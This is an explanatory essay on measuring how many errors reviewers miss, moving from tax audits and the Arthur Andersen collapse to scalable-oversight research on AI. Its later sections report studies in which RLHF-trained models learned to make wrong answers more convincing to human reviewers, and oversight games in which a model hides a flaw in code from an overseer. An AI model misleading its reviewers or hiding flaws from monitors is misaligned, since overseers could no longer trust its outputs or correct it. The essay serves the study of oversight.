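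The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of chance producing the latest fall at 1 in 14,000. Had the earlier trend continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. The firms may have become much better, but the inspectors may also have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget and staff. The four reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

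Results from other firms don't settle the question. BDO, a smaller firm, had a rate of 34% in 2025, down from 60% the year before. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* counts 18 deficient audits out of 30 for that earlier year. Rates could fall at several firms at once because inspectors became more lenient with everyone, because the whole industry responded to earlier criticism, or because inspectors changed which audits they chose.

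The PCAOB could investigate by having today's inspectors re-inspect a sample of audits from 2023 as anchor cases, without seeing the original findings. If they found far fewer deficiencies, the inspectors' standards must have changed. This wouldn't show whether the board had removed findings afterwards, so someone would also have to compare the draft reports with the published ones. Future comparisons may be even harder because the new board plans to examine each firm's system of quality control instead of looking for deficiencies in particular audits.

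Buechel and Muehlheusser point out in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* that when outsiders see only how many violations an inspector detects, strict monitoring of a well-behaved group can produce the same count as lax monitoring of a badly behaved one.

### Detection-controlled estimation

The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a statistical approach to this problem, which he named in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). It starts from a simple equation:

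P(detected violation) = P(violation) × P(detection, given a violation)

Suppose tax examiners find evasion on 12% of returns. Evasion might be present on 20% of returns, with examiners catching 60% of those cases, or on 40%, with examiners catching 30%. Examining more returns would make the 12% figure more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

The analyst needs something that affects either evasion or detection, but not both. The examiner assigned to a return can affect whether evasion is detected but not whether it occurred, because the taxpayer has already decided whether to evade. If two examiners receive similar returns, and one finds evasion on 15% of them and the other on 10%, the second examiner's detection rate must be two-thirds of the first's. The actual detection rates could still be 90% and 60%, or 30% and 20%.

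Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, shows that estimates of the actual evasion and detection rates depend on the mathematical form of the model. If every characteristic of a taxpayer or an examiner multiplies the probability by a fixed amount, the data cannot be used to determine the rates, because halving all the detection rates and doubling all the evasion rates gives the same predictions. In other models, the effects get smaller as a probability approaches 100%, so the pattern of effects provides some information about the rates, but the estimates are only as reliable as the assumed pattern.

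Feinstein applied a model with two equations to audits that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) carried out for research in 1982 and 1985. One equation is for how much income a taxpayer hides, and the other is for how much of that income the examiner finds, which can be all, some or none. In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 returns in the sample, enough for the model to estimate a separate detection rate for each of them.

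The average examiner found about half of the hidden income, and examiners varied widely. Differences between examiners explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers did. An analyst who assumed all examiners were equally good could therefore have mistaken taxpayers with strict examiners for unusually dishonest taxpayers.

Feinstein trusts the comparisons between examiners more than the 50% average. In effect, the model finds the best examiners in the data, assigns them a high detection rate and measures everyone else against them. That rate ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the version of the model. If the best examiners actually found only half of the hidden income, the true average would be much lower than 50%. Feinstein suggests giving a set of reference cases to outstanding examiners, whose results could show how much the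 others miss.

The IRS had already done something similar. In a 1976 study, examiners checked returns in the usual way, and then some returns were examined again using records that examiners didn't normally see, which revealed a lot of evasion that the first examination had missed. The IRS used this and other special studies to estimate total evasion, and its figure for unpaid tax in 1987 was $84.9 billion, compared with Feinstein's $83.7 billion. The close match between two very different methods is encouraging, although both could miss income that leaves no record.

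When Feinstein modeled inflated deductions and unreported income separately, the estimated detection rate was slightly lower for deductions, even though they are supposed to be easier to catch because they leave a paper trail. This result should make us more cautious.

The model also assumes that examiners never report evasion that isn't there. Without that assumption, an examiner who found more evasion than colleagues might have a lower threshold for disallowing doubtful claims rather than more skill. The X-ray study could separate skill from threshold because it also recorded missed cases, which tax data do not include.

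If the best examiners get the most suspicious returns, they will find more evasion partly because there is more to find. Feinstein adjusts for recorded facts such as income and occupation, but an office may assign returns to examiners for reasons that aren't in the data.

The same problem affects comparisons of audit partners, the senior accountants who lead audits, if a firm gives its riskiest clients to its best partners. An evaluator can instead compare successive partners on the same client, which removes the effect of any differences between clients that stay the same over time. This comparison fails if the firm changed partners because the client had become riskier.

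### The fall of Arthur Andersen

Sometimes an event makes detection more likely in one group but not another. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen audited roughly a fifth of large American listed companies. These companies had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and investors betting on a fall in share prices were looking too.

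Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen's collapse, so it could not have affected a company's decision to commit these frauds.

The calculation rests on two assumptions: fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among the former Andersen clients. The share of companies exposed in each group is the share committing fraud multiplied by the chance of detection. Dividing one group's share by the other's cancels out the amount of fraud, leaving:

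normal detection rate = share of other companies exposed / share of former Andersen clients exposed

For accounting restatements, where a company corrects accounts it has already published, the ratio and totals that Dyck and colleagues report imply about 51 cases among the former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 among the others (4.9%). The normal detection rate is therefore 4.9 / 14.4, or 34%. They repeated the calculation for three other measures:

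| Type of case | Cases in both groups | Normal detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 21 | 29% |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| All securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement releases | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues rely most on the first two, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but not, for example, secret price-fixing. Combining these two gives a detection rate of 33%, with an interval from 24% to 45%. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that someone eventually exposed, so the total share committing it was probably about 10%.

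The first assumption looks reasonable. Andersen's clients were not significantly worse than other companies on any of eight measures of actual or likely misreporting in 1998–2000. Slightly more of Andersen's clients had restatements (16.4% compared with 13.7%), but the difference could be due to chance. If Andersen's clients did misreport that much more often, the normal detection rate for restatements would be about 40% instead of 34%.

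Andersen also had more clients in some industries, such as utilities, and fewer in others, such as banking. Leaving out the industries where it had unusually many or few clients made little difference to the result. Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. This suggests that the former clients were not simply more prone to fraud. It also suggests that the scrutiny did not only expose frauds sooner, because we would then expect fewer discoveries among the former clients in the later period.

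The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, so 33% is best read as an upper limit. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of fraud among the former clients, the normal detection rate would be 80% of 33%, or about 26%.

False alarms could push the estimate the other way. A nervous new auditor might insist on correcting a borderline accounting choice that a colleague would have accepted, and the method would count this as misreporting that normally goes undetected. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect new auditors' lower threshold for objecting. The fraud cases are also unproven allegations, because companies nearly always settle before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

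An organization that uses AI could run a cleaner version of this experiment by randomly assigning 1,000 outputs to ordinary review and another 1,000 to a much more thorough review. If ordinary reviewers found 20 real errors and the thorough reviewers found 60, ordinary review would be catching at most about a third of errors. Random assignment makes the first assumption true on average, and experts could check each reported error to remove false alarms. The result would describe ordinary review as a whole, because 20 errors spread over several overseers would be too few to score each overseer.

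### Capture–recapture

Evaluators can also estimate the number of missed errors from how much two reviewers' findings overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two reviewers independently check the same document. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 40 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If the second reviewer's 30 errors are half of the total, there are 60 errors:

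estimated total = (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) / errors in common = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together they found 50 different errors, so about ten remain. The first reviewer's catch rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%. With an overlap this small, the estimated total has a standard error of about 5.5, so the number remaining could easily be close to zero or around 20.

The method needs no reference answers for the errors that both reviewers missed, but it assumes that everything they reported is a real error and that one reviewer finding an error makes the other no more or less likely to find it. The second assumption fails when some errors are easier to see than others, even if the reviewers never speak to each other.

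Suppose a document has 40 easy errors, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which each catches 10% of the time. On average:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Found by each reviewer | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Found by both | 32.4 | 0.4 | 32.8 |
| Missed by both | 0.4 | 32.4 | 32.8 |

The formula gives 40 × 40 / 32.8, or about 49 errors, and a catch rate of 82%. There are actually 80 errors, and each reviewer catches 50%. The reviewers' findings overlap so much because both found the easy errors, but under the formula, a large overlap means that they found nearly everything. The estimate implies that they missed one or two errors, when they missed about 33.

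Separating the errors by difficulty would solve this in theory, since the formula gives 40 for each column. In practice, the two reviewers would find no hard errors in common about two-thirds of the time, and the formula would then divide by zero. The evaluator would also have to know which errors were hard without relying on who found them.

Differences in expertise cause the opposite mistake. Suppose there are 40 arithmetic errors and 40 invented citations. One reviewer catches 90% of the arithmetic errors and 10% of the citations, and the other does the reverse. Each finds 40 errors, but they have only about seven in common, so the formula gives a total of about 222 instead of 80. If reviewers shared some blind spots but not others, the two mistakes could partly cancel out, and the overlap alone wouldn't show by how much.

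With more reviewers, an evaluator can count how many errors were found by one person, by two people, and so on, and fit a model in which errors vary in difficulty. This helps estimate the number of errors that people sometimes catch, but not the number so persuasive that nobody ever catches them, because reviewers would write the same reports whether a document had ten such errors or 1,000. To find those, someone has to check a sample of the approved work using information the reviewers didn't have, as the IRS did when it gave its examiners extra records.

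## Sandwiching experiments: non-experts checked against experts

To find the errors that every reviewer misses, an evaluator needs someone who knows more than the reviewers. Such people become harder to find as AI improves, because the model may know more than the people checking it. Sandwiching experiments study this situation by having non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, then having experts who know more than the model score the result.

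*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tried out the sandwiching design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The paper illustrates the design with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has learned from more medical research than any one doctor has, but also from debunked studies and social media posts. People with no medical training try to get it to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. They try different methods until they are confident that one works. Doctors then judge the model's advice, and if it is bad, the researchers change the method and start again.

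The doctors don't take part until the end because the experiment imitates a future in which nobody knows more than the model. If the non-experts could consult a doctor earlier, good advice might be due only to the doctor's help.

In sandwiching, the gap between expert and non-expert performance sets the difficulty. A case is suitable if experts usually get it right and non-experts usually don't. The evaluator therefore has to measure how well both groups do, and the model's performance has to fall between theirs.

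### Measuring the gap

GPQA compares experts with non-experts on the same 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which were written by experts. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or studying for a PhD in the subject got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the subject got 34%, although they spent over 30 minutes on average and could search the web.

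Random guessing would score 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in 2023, between the two groups but only just above the non-experts.

GPQA Diamond, a popular subset of GPQA, keeps the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The original answers to these questions exaggerate the gap between experts and non-experts. The two experts have a perfect score because the questions were selected that way, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky, so other experts would do worse. To measure the gap fairly on this subset, an evaluator needs new experts and new non-experts.

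GPQA also measures the gap between experts and non-experts in answering questions, which can differ from the gap in checking answers. A non-expert who couldn't solve a physics problem might still spot an arithmetic slip in the model's solution, while an expert might skim the solution because it is fluent and miss the slip. A study of oversight should therefore also have both groups judge a sample of the model's answers.

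### People and a model answering together

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by limiting participants to chatting with the model, not retraining it, and by using existing answer keys instead of experts. The model was an early Anthropic chat assistant, much weaker than today's models, so the experiment is now more useful for its method than for its scores.

Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the exam-style test that ChatBench also used, and from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. QuALITY's stories are about 5,000 words long and normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. The "experts" on QuALITY therefore differed from participants mainly in having time to read the whole story.

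| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, answering directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best result with step-by-step reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On both tests, people with the model beat the model's best result by about ten percentage points. (The expert figure for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do, so nobody had measured that side of the gap.)

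Only five people worked on each test, and Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each group for scoring too high without the model (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). They had a reason, since someone who outperforms the model doesn't count as a non-expert. But including these two would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%, and dropping them makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help.

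Participants also answered different random sets of 100 questions with and without the model. An unusually easy or hard set could shift a score by up to four or five points (one standard error). That is too little to explain their improvement over working alone, but it could account for part of their lead over the model.

Also unlike real overseers, participants saw the correct answer after each question. This could have taught them when to trust the model, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work. Their confidence rose much more than that when they had the model's help. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

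### How deference can produce the same result

A pair can outscore both of its members even if the person never examines the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60. The model is right 65% of the time, equally often on both kinds of question. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the rest, the scores are:

| | 40 questions the person knows | 60 questions the person doesn't know | Total |
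|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Model alone | 26 | 39 | 65 |
| Person who defers when unsure | 40 | 39 | 79 |

The pair beats the model by 14 points because the model is wrong on 14 of the questions the person knows. An evaluator who calculated a catch rate would credit the person with catching 14 of the model's 35 errors, or 40%. But the person would have given the same 14 answers without seeing the model's, and they accepted all 21 of the model's other errors.

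This advantage disappears when the model correctly answers every question the person knows. If the model still scores 65% but its correct answers include all 40 that the person knows, it gets only 25 of the other 60 right. The pair then scores 40 + 25 = 65, the same as the model alone.

The same calculation comes close to Bowman and colleagues' results. An unaided score of 57% on MMLU implies that people knew about 43% of the answers. If they had copied the model's direct answers for the rest, they would have scored 76%, or 80% with its step-by-step answers. They scored 75%. On QuALITY, the calculation predicts 72% or 77%, and they scored 77%. These predictions are probably a little high, since the questions people can't answer are likely to be harder for the model too.

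The match doesn't prove that participants deferred to the model. They reported learning to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option separately, resetting the conversation each time, to check whether its answers were consistent. These are reasonable ways to catch errors, but the scores don't show whether participants caught any.

### Longer conversations and wrong answers

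Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, looked for signs of deference in Bowman and colleagues' transcripts. On MMLU, people sent an average of 5.60 messages before a wrong answer and 4.52 before a right one. They were most accurate when they sent none. Repeating the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern, but on QuALITY, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy.

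Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the MMLU questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others, which may explain some of the improvement. Accuracy was high when people sent the model no messages, which suggests that they often skipped it when they knew the answer. The evidence that they deferred on the other questions is weaker, because hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers.

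Suppose half the questions are easy, and people send an average of 3.4 messages per question and answer 90% correctly. On the hard half, they send an average of 6.2 messages and answer 60% correctly. Even if conversation length makes no difference to accuracy within either half, wrong answers will follow an average of 5.64 messages and right ones 4.52, almost exactly as in the data. The conversations might even have helped a lot, for instance by raising accuracy on hard questions from 40% to 60%.

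All four participants answered the same 100 questions with the model, so an analyst could compare long and short conversations about the same question. This would control for question difficulty, but a participant who already knew the answer would still tend to have a shorter conversation. Asking participants for their own answer before they see the model's would help account for what they already knew.

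The QuALITY result fits Recchia and colleagues' explanation, because people who couldn't finish the story would rarely know the answer themselves. But the five-minute limit also kept people from talking to the model much longer about hard questions than easy ones, which could hide a link between conversation length and accuracy.

### Does questioning the model reveal its errors?

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, in which people gave their view before consulting the model. The questions came from contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language that almost nobody speaks. Each question had two possible answers, and the model got 75% right.

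In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, without using the web. For half of them, the model first presented an argument for each answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that people were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers.

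Each participant had exactly one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and the longer version mentions 72 conversations where the person was right anyway. From this and the overall accuracy, we can work out how people did in each situation:

| Model's direct answer | Conversations | Person's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 576 | about 82% |
| Wrong | 192 | 38% |

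People had a catch rate of 38% and a false-alarm rate of about 18%, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.6. They could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but not well. Right answers were three times as common as wrong ones, so the harm from rejecting 18% of them outweighed the benefit of catching 38% of the wrong ones.

The 72 successes also overstate how many errors people caught by questioning the model. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer during the conversation, so the person may have just accepted it. Another 12 involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information. In the remaining 40, about 21% of the 192 wrong answers, people found contradictions in the model's replies or pieced together the right answer from several of them.

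Seeing arguments for both answers had no significant effect on overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. People who saw the arguments did better when the model's direct answer was wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer overall, so part of the improvement could come from a lower threshold for rejecting it. If that were the whole explanation, they should also have rejected more right answers, but Recchia and colleagues found no such increase. The comparison was exploratory and needs repeating.

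### Does checking online reveal them?

The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants:

1. moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was;
2. read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always, and moved the slider again;
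3. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and moved the slider a last time.

A randomly chosen half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. For a Lojban translation, GPT-4 might suggest checking the exact meaning of a particular verb.

The suggestions didn't improve accuracy. People who received them got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for people who didn't and 75% for GPT-4 alone. When GPT-4 was wrong, the two groups were about equally accurate. When it was right, the group with suggestions moved less towards its answer. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of those suggestions likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

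These overall scores can't show how many of GPT-4's errors people caught, but the slider is more informative. People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Over the whole process, their confidence rose by 0.72 less on the log-odds scale when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

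Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Many participants wrote that they had become more confident because they found nothing to contradict the AI. Becoming more confident for this reason can be sensible in a single case. Suppose research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds no contradiction should become 82% confident, and will sometimes be wrong. Someone who finds one should drop to 43%.

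However, average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall. In this example, it rises by 0.41 log-odds for 60% of them and falls by 1.39 for the other 40%, an average change of −0.31. The average change is negative for any informative evidence that people weigh correctly, so the observed rise suggests that they overestimated how much the evidence they found supported the wrong answers. Alternatively, some people may still have been learning to trust GPT-4, since they knew only that it was usually right. It is also possible that, with only 12 wrong answers, the web was by chance misleading about several of them.

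### When the AI makes reviewers look alike

Ten more people answered the same 48 questions using the web but no AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with four for people who saw GPT-4's answer without the suggestions. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

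If everyone had an independent 75% chance on every question, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points. Without AI the scores varied much more than that, so some people were probably much better researchers than others. With GPT-4's answer in front of them, people varied less than independent luck would produce, which is what we would expect if most of them gave the same answers as the AI. (Very easy and very hard questions would also reduce the variation, but both groups had the same questions.)

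An evaluator who scored only the final answers might conclude that the 106 people were about equally skilled, when deference had hidden their differences. The group without AI was small, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random. This comparison would be worth repeating with more people, because it bears directly on whether assisted accuracy can identify good overseers.

Recchia and colleagues recommend requiring any new oversight method to outperform simple deference to the model. They tested only simple methods with two-option questions, so their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods, such as having two AIs debate in front of a judge.

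### Finding the error itself

Someone choosing between two answers can reject the wrong one by guessing, but it is much harder to guess which step of a long solution is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), by two of the same researchers and two others, presents datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts marked the solutions as correct or flawed, and most of the datasets also record what the error is.

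A reviewer receives one score for telling correct solutions from flawed ones and another for identifying the same error as the expert in the flawed ones. The correct solutions make it possible to calculate a false-alarm rate. Some errors are models' own mistakes, such as those in the medical set with adversarially chosen questions, while experts planted others by writing flawed solutions to GPQA Diamond questions.

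GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct GPQA solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the errors. An evaluator who scored only the verdicts would have missed this difference.

The researchers mainly tested AI models, with some human experts for comparison. These are the shares of errors identified:

| Dataset | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, adversarially chosen questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
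| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 87% | 87% (one expert) |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments about code with the right verdict but faulty reasons | 40% | 26% |

Both people and models did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict for faulty reasons. A reviewer who checks only the conclusion will approve all of these arguments.

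A low human score may not mean the expert missed the error. The reference answer is another expert's description of what is wrong, and two competent people may describe the problem differently or object to different steps. An AI model decided whether the descriptions matched, which adds another source of mistakes. Before using these datasets to rank human overseers, an evaluator should have people check a sample of the answers the AI marked as failures.

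### When no expert outperforms the model

GPQA can no longer be used to sandwich the best models because they now outscore the experts. OpenAI's *Introducing FrontierScience* reports that GPT-4 scored 39% and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, compared with 70% for experts. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

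The experts' verdicts stop working as reference answers once the model is more accurate than they are. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time and the experts 90%, and their errors are independent. The experts will correct a real error on 4.5% of questions but reject a right answer on 9.5%, so about two-thirds of the model's apparent errors are expert mistakes. A reviewer who correctly accepts the model's answer when the experts are wrong will be scored as missing an error, and one who defers to common expert opinion will look like a skilled overseer.

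Researchers can still run the experiment with an older or smaller model that experts do outperform. If non-experts supervise it successfully, their method may also work for a stronger model, provided that the stronger model makes similar errors. Experts scoring the experiment can't catch errors that no expert would recognize, and those may be the main concern with a model that knows more than everyone. Researchers could partly test whether the method would carry over by having complete beginners, students and near-experts supervise the same model. If it works about equally well for all three groups, there is more reason to think it will work when the model knows much more than its supervisor.

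The evaluator can also look for reference answers that don't depend on an expert's judgment. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against thorough tests, and a forecast eventually turns out to be right or wrong. The evaluator can also plant errors, including ones that no expert could find unaided, or create the gap artificially by withholding something from the reviewers, as the time limit on QuALITY did. These approaches are harder to use for open-ended work such as legal strategy or policy advice, where there may be no test to run and the effects of a bad recommendation can take years to appear.

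## The same reviewers facing more persuasive models

In a sandwiching experiment, the model stays the same while people try to supervise it. Developers, however, keep retraining their models, often to give answers that people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a sample of answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the main model to raise its predicted ratings. Ratings may rise because the answers are better, but they may also rise because wrong answers look better, and the same reviewers would then catch fewer errors.

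### Before and after training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer to a two-option reading question from QuALITY. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. For each task, the model answered 250 questions both before and after training. The researchers assigned the answers to reviewers at random, didn't tell them which version of the model had written each one, and never showed anyone the same question twice.

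They trained one reading model on ratings of answers to similar questions and another on general ratings from a public chatbot site. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which roughly imitated how the students checked code.

True accuracy barely changed. For the model trained on general ratings, it was about 52% before and 50% after, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique. People nevertheless approved of more answers:

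| | Reading, ratings of similar answers | Reading, general ratings | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Reviewers' wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Catch rate | 59.0% → 34.9% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

(Wen and colleagues report the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which is one minus the catch rate, and call it the false-positive rate.)

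The catch rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Without this restriction, the catch rate could fall just because the retrained model had stopped making mistakes that were easy to catch. Since the questions are the same, the change in how the model answered must have made its errors harder to catch.

### Why this is a rise in difficulty

The same pool of people judged both versions without knowing which was which, so a loss of skill can't explain the results. Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the task and training, made more mistakes on the retrained model's answers, so the results don't come from a few gullible reviewers either. Reviewers put at least as much effort into judging the retrained model. They used the full three minutes on both sets of reading answers and spent slightly longer on the retrained model's programs (558 seconds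 compared with 540).

Reviewers might instead have raised their threshold for rejecting an answer, but then they would have approved more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Each extra approval adds a wrong verdict if the answer is wrong and removes one if it is right. In programming, approvals and wrong verdicts both rose by about 14 per 100 programs, so if true accuracy didn't change, reviewers approved about 14 more wrong programs and almost no more right ones. With general ratings, they approved about eight more wrong reading answers per 100 and one more right answer. With ratings of similar answers, they approved 11 more wrong answers and five fewer right ones.

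Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of approval and tested them on 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and people's catch rate fell much less than after training on approval. This suggests that rewarding approval made the errors harder to catch, and that further training doesn't always have this effect.

It is less clear how often ordinary training does this. In the ICLR Blogposts critique, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll point out that Wen and colleagues cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that predicted ratings never saw the stories, so it couldn't reward correct answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the version with general ratings using full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close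 to chance.

They did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the errors that remained after their training were harder to catch. People did catch fewer of the original retrained model's errors, but the critique gives good reason to doubt that the effect would be as large in a well-run training process. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised satisfaction ratings and also increased misleading language. This makes some effect plausible but doesn't show how many errors people would miss.

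### A debate or a single adviser

Errors are also easier to catch when someone argues against them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave judges questions from the QuALITY dataset about stories that only the AI models could read. In a debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers. In another condition, a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help.

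Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and using another model to pick the most convincing one. Judges became less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. The evidence for both trends comes from AI judges, not people.

When the adviser is very persuasive, the design guarantees some of the decline. If a judge agrees with the adviser on 80 of 100 questions, and the adviser is right on only 50, the judge must accept at least 30 wrong answers and can't score above 70%. But a judge who simply agreed more often would also accept more right answers, which would offset the harm until the judge had accepted all of them. Khan and colleagues found that extra persuasiveness helped advisers more when they were arguing for the wrong answer. They suggest that the models already argued well for right answers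 and so had less room to improve there.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges on nine tasks. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned an answer to defend, but stronger debaters improved accuracy only slightly. Judges had more trouble with wrong answers the adviser would have chosen itself than with wrong answers in general. Kenton and colleagues assigned wrong answers regardless of a question's difficulty, and they suggest that the questions a model gets wrong on its own are harder than average. If so, testing overseers on assigned errors will overstate how many of the model's own errors they catch.

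Adding a critic doesn't always help a weaker judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI judges check stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems. A critic reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five pairs of models, but debate had no clear benefit in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research that found larger models' outputs harder to critique, so errors may become harder to catch as models grow.

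Newer studies with people have found smaller benefits from debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people, using Claude Opus 4.5 to make the arguments. Each person chose between two claims about an unfamiliar technology, then chose again after seeing the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with a debate and went from 51% to 49% with a single adviser. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages match groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that chance could easily produce the nine-point gap between their final scores.

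In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged claims about COVID-19 were right 70% of the time after a debate. Human accuracy after a debate thus fell from 88% in the 2024 study to 70% in this one and 58% in the 2026 study. The studies used different questions and different judges, so we can't tell how much of the decline is due to improvements in the models.

### Elo ratings for overseers and their opponents

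Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put overseers and the systems they oversee on one scale. They had AI models play four games against each other. In one, a model hides a flaw in a program and the overseer tries to detect it. Each model gets one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, estimated from a table of how often each overseer beat each opponent. The ratings use the Elo formula from chess:

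P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Here E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is the opponent's. An overseer rated 400 points above the opponent should win 10 times out of 11.

This is the Rasch model in different units. Because 10 equals e^2.303, we can divide both ratings by 400/2.303, or about 174, and write:

θ = E_G / 174

b = E_H / 174

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

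The overseer's rating represents the reviewer's ability, and the opponent's rating represents the difficulty of the case. A 174-point rise in a model's opponent rating lowers the overseer's log-odds of success by one.

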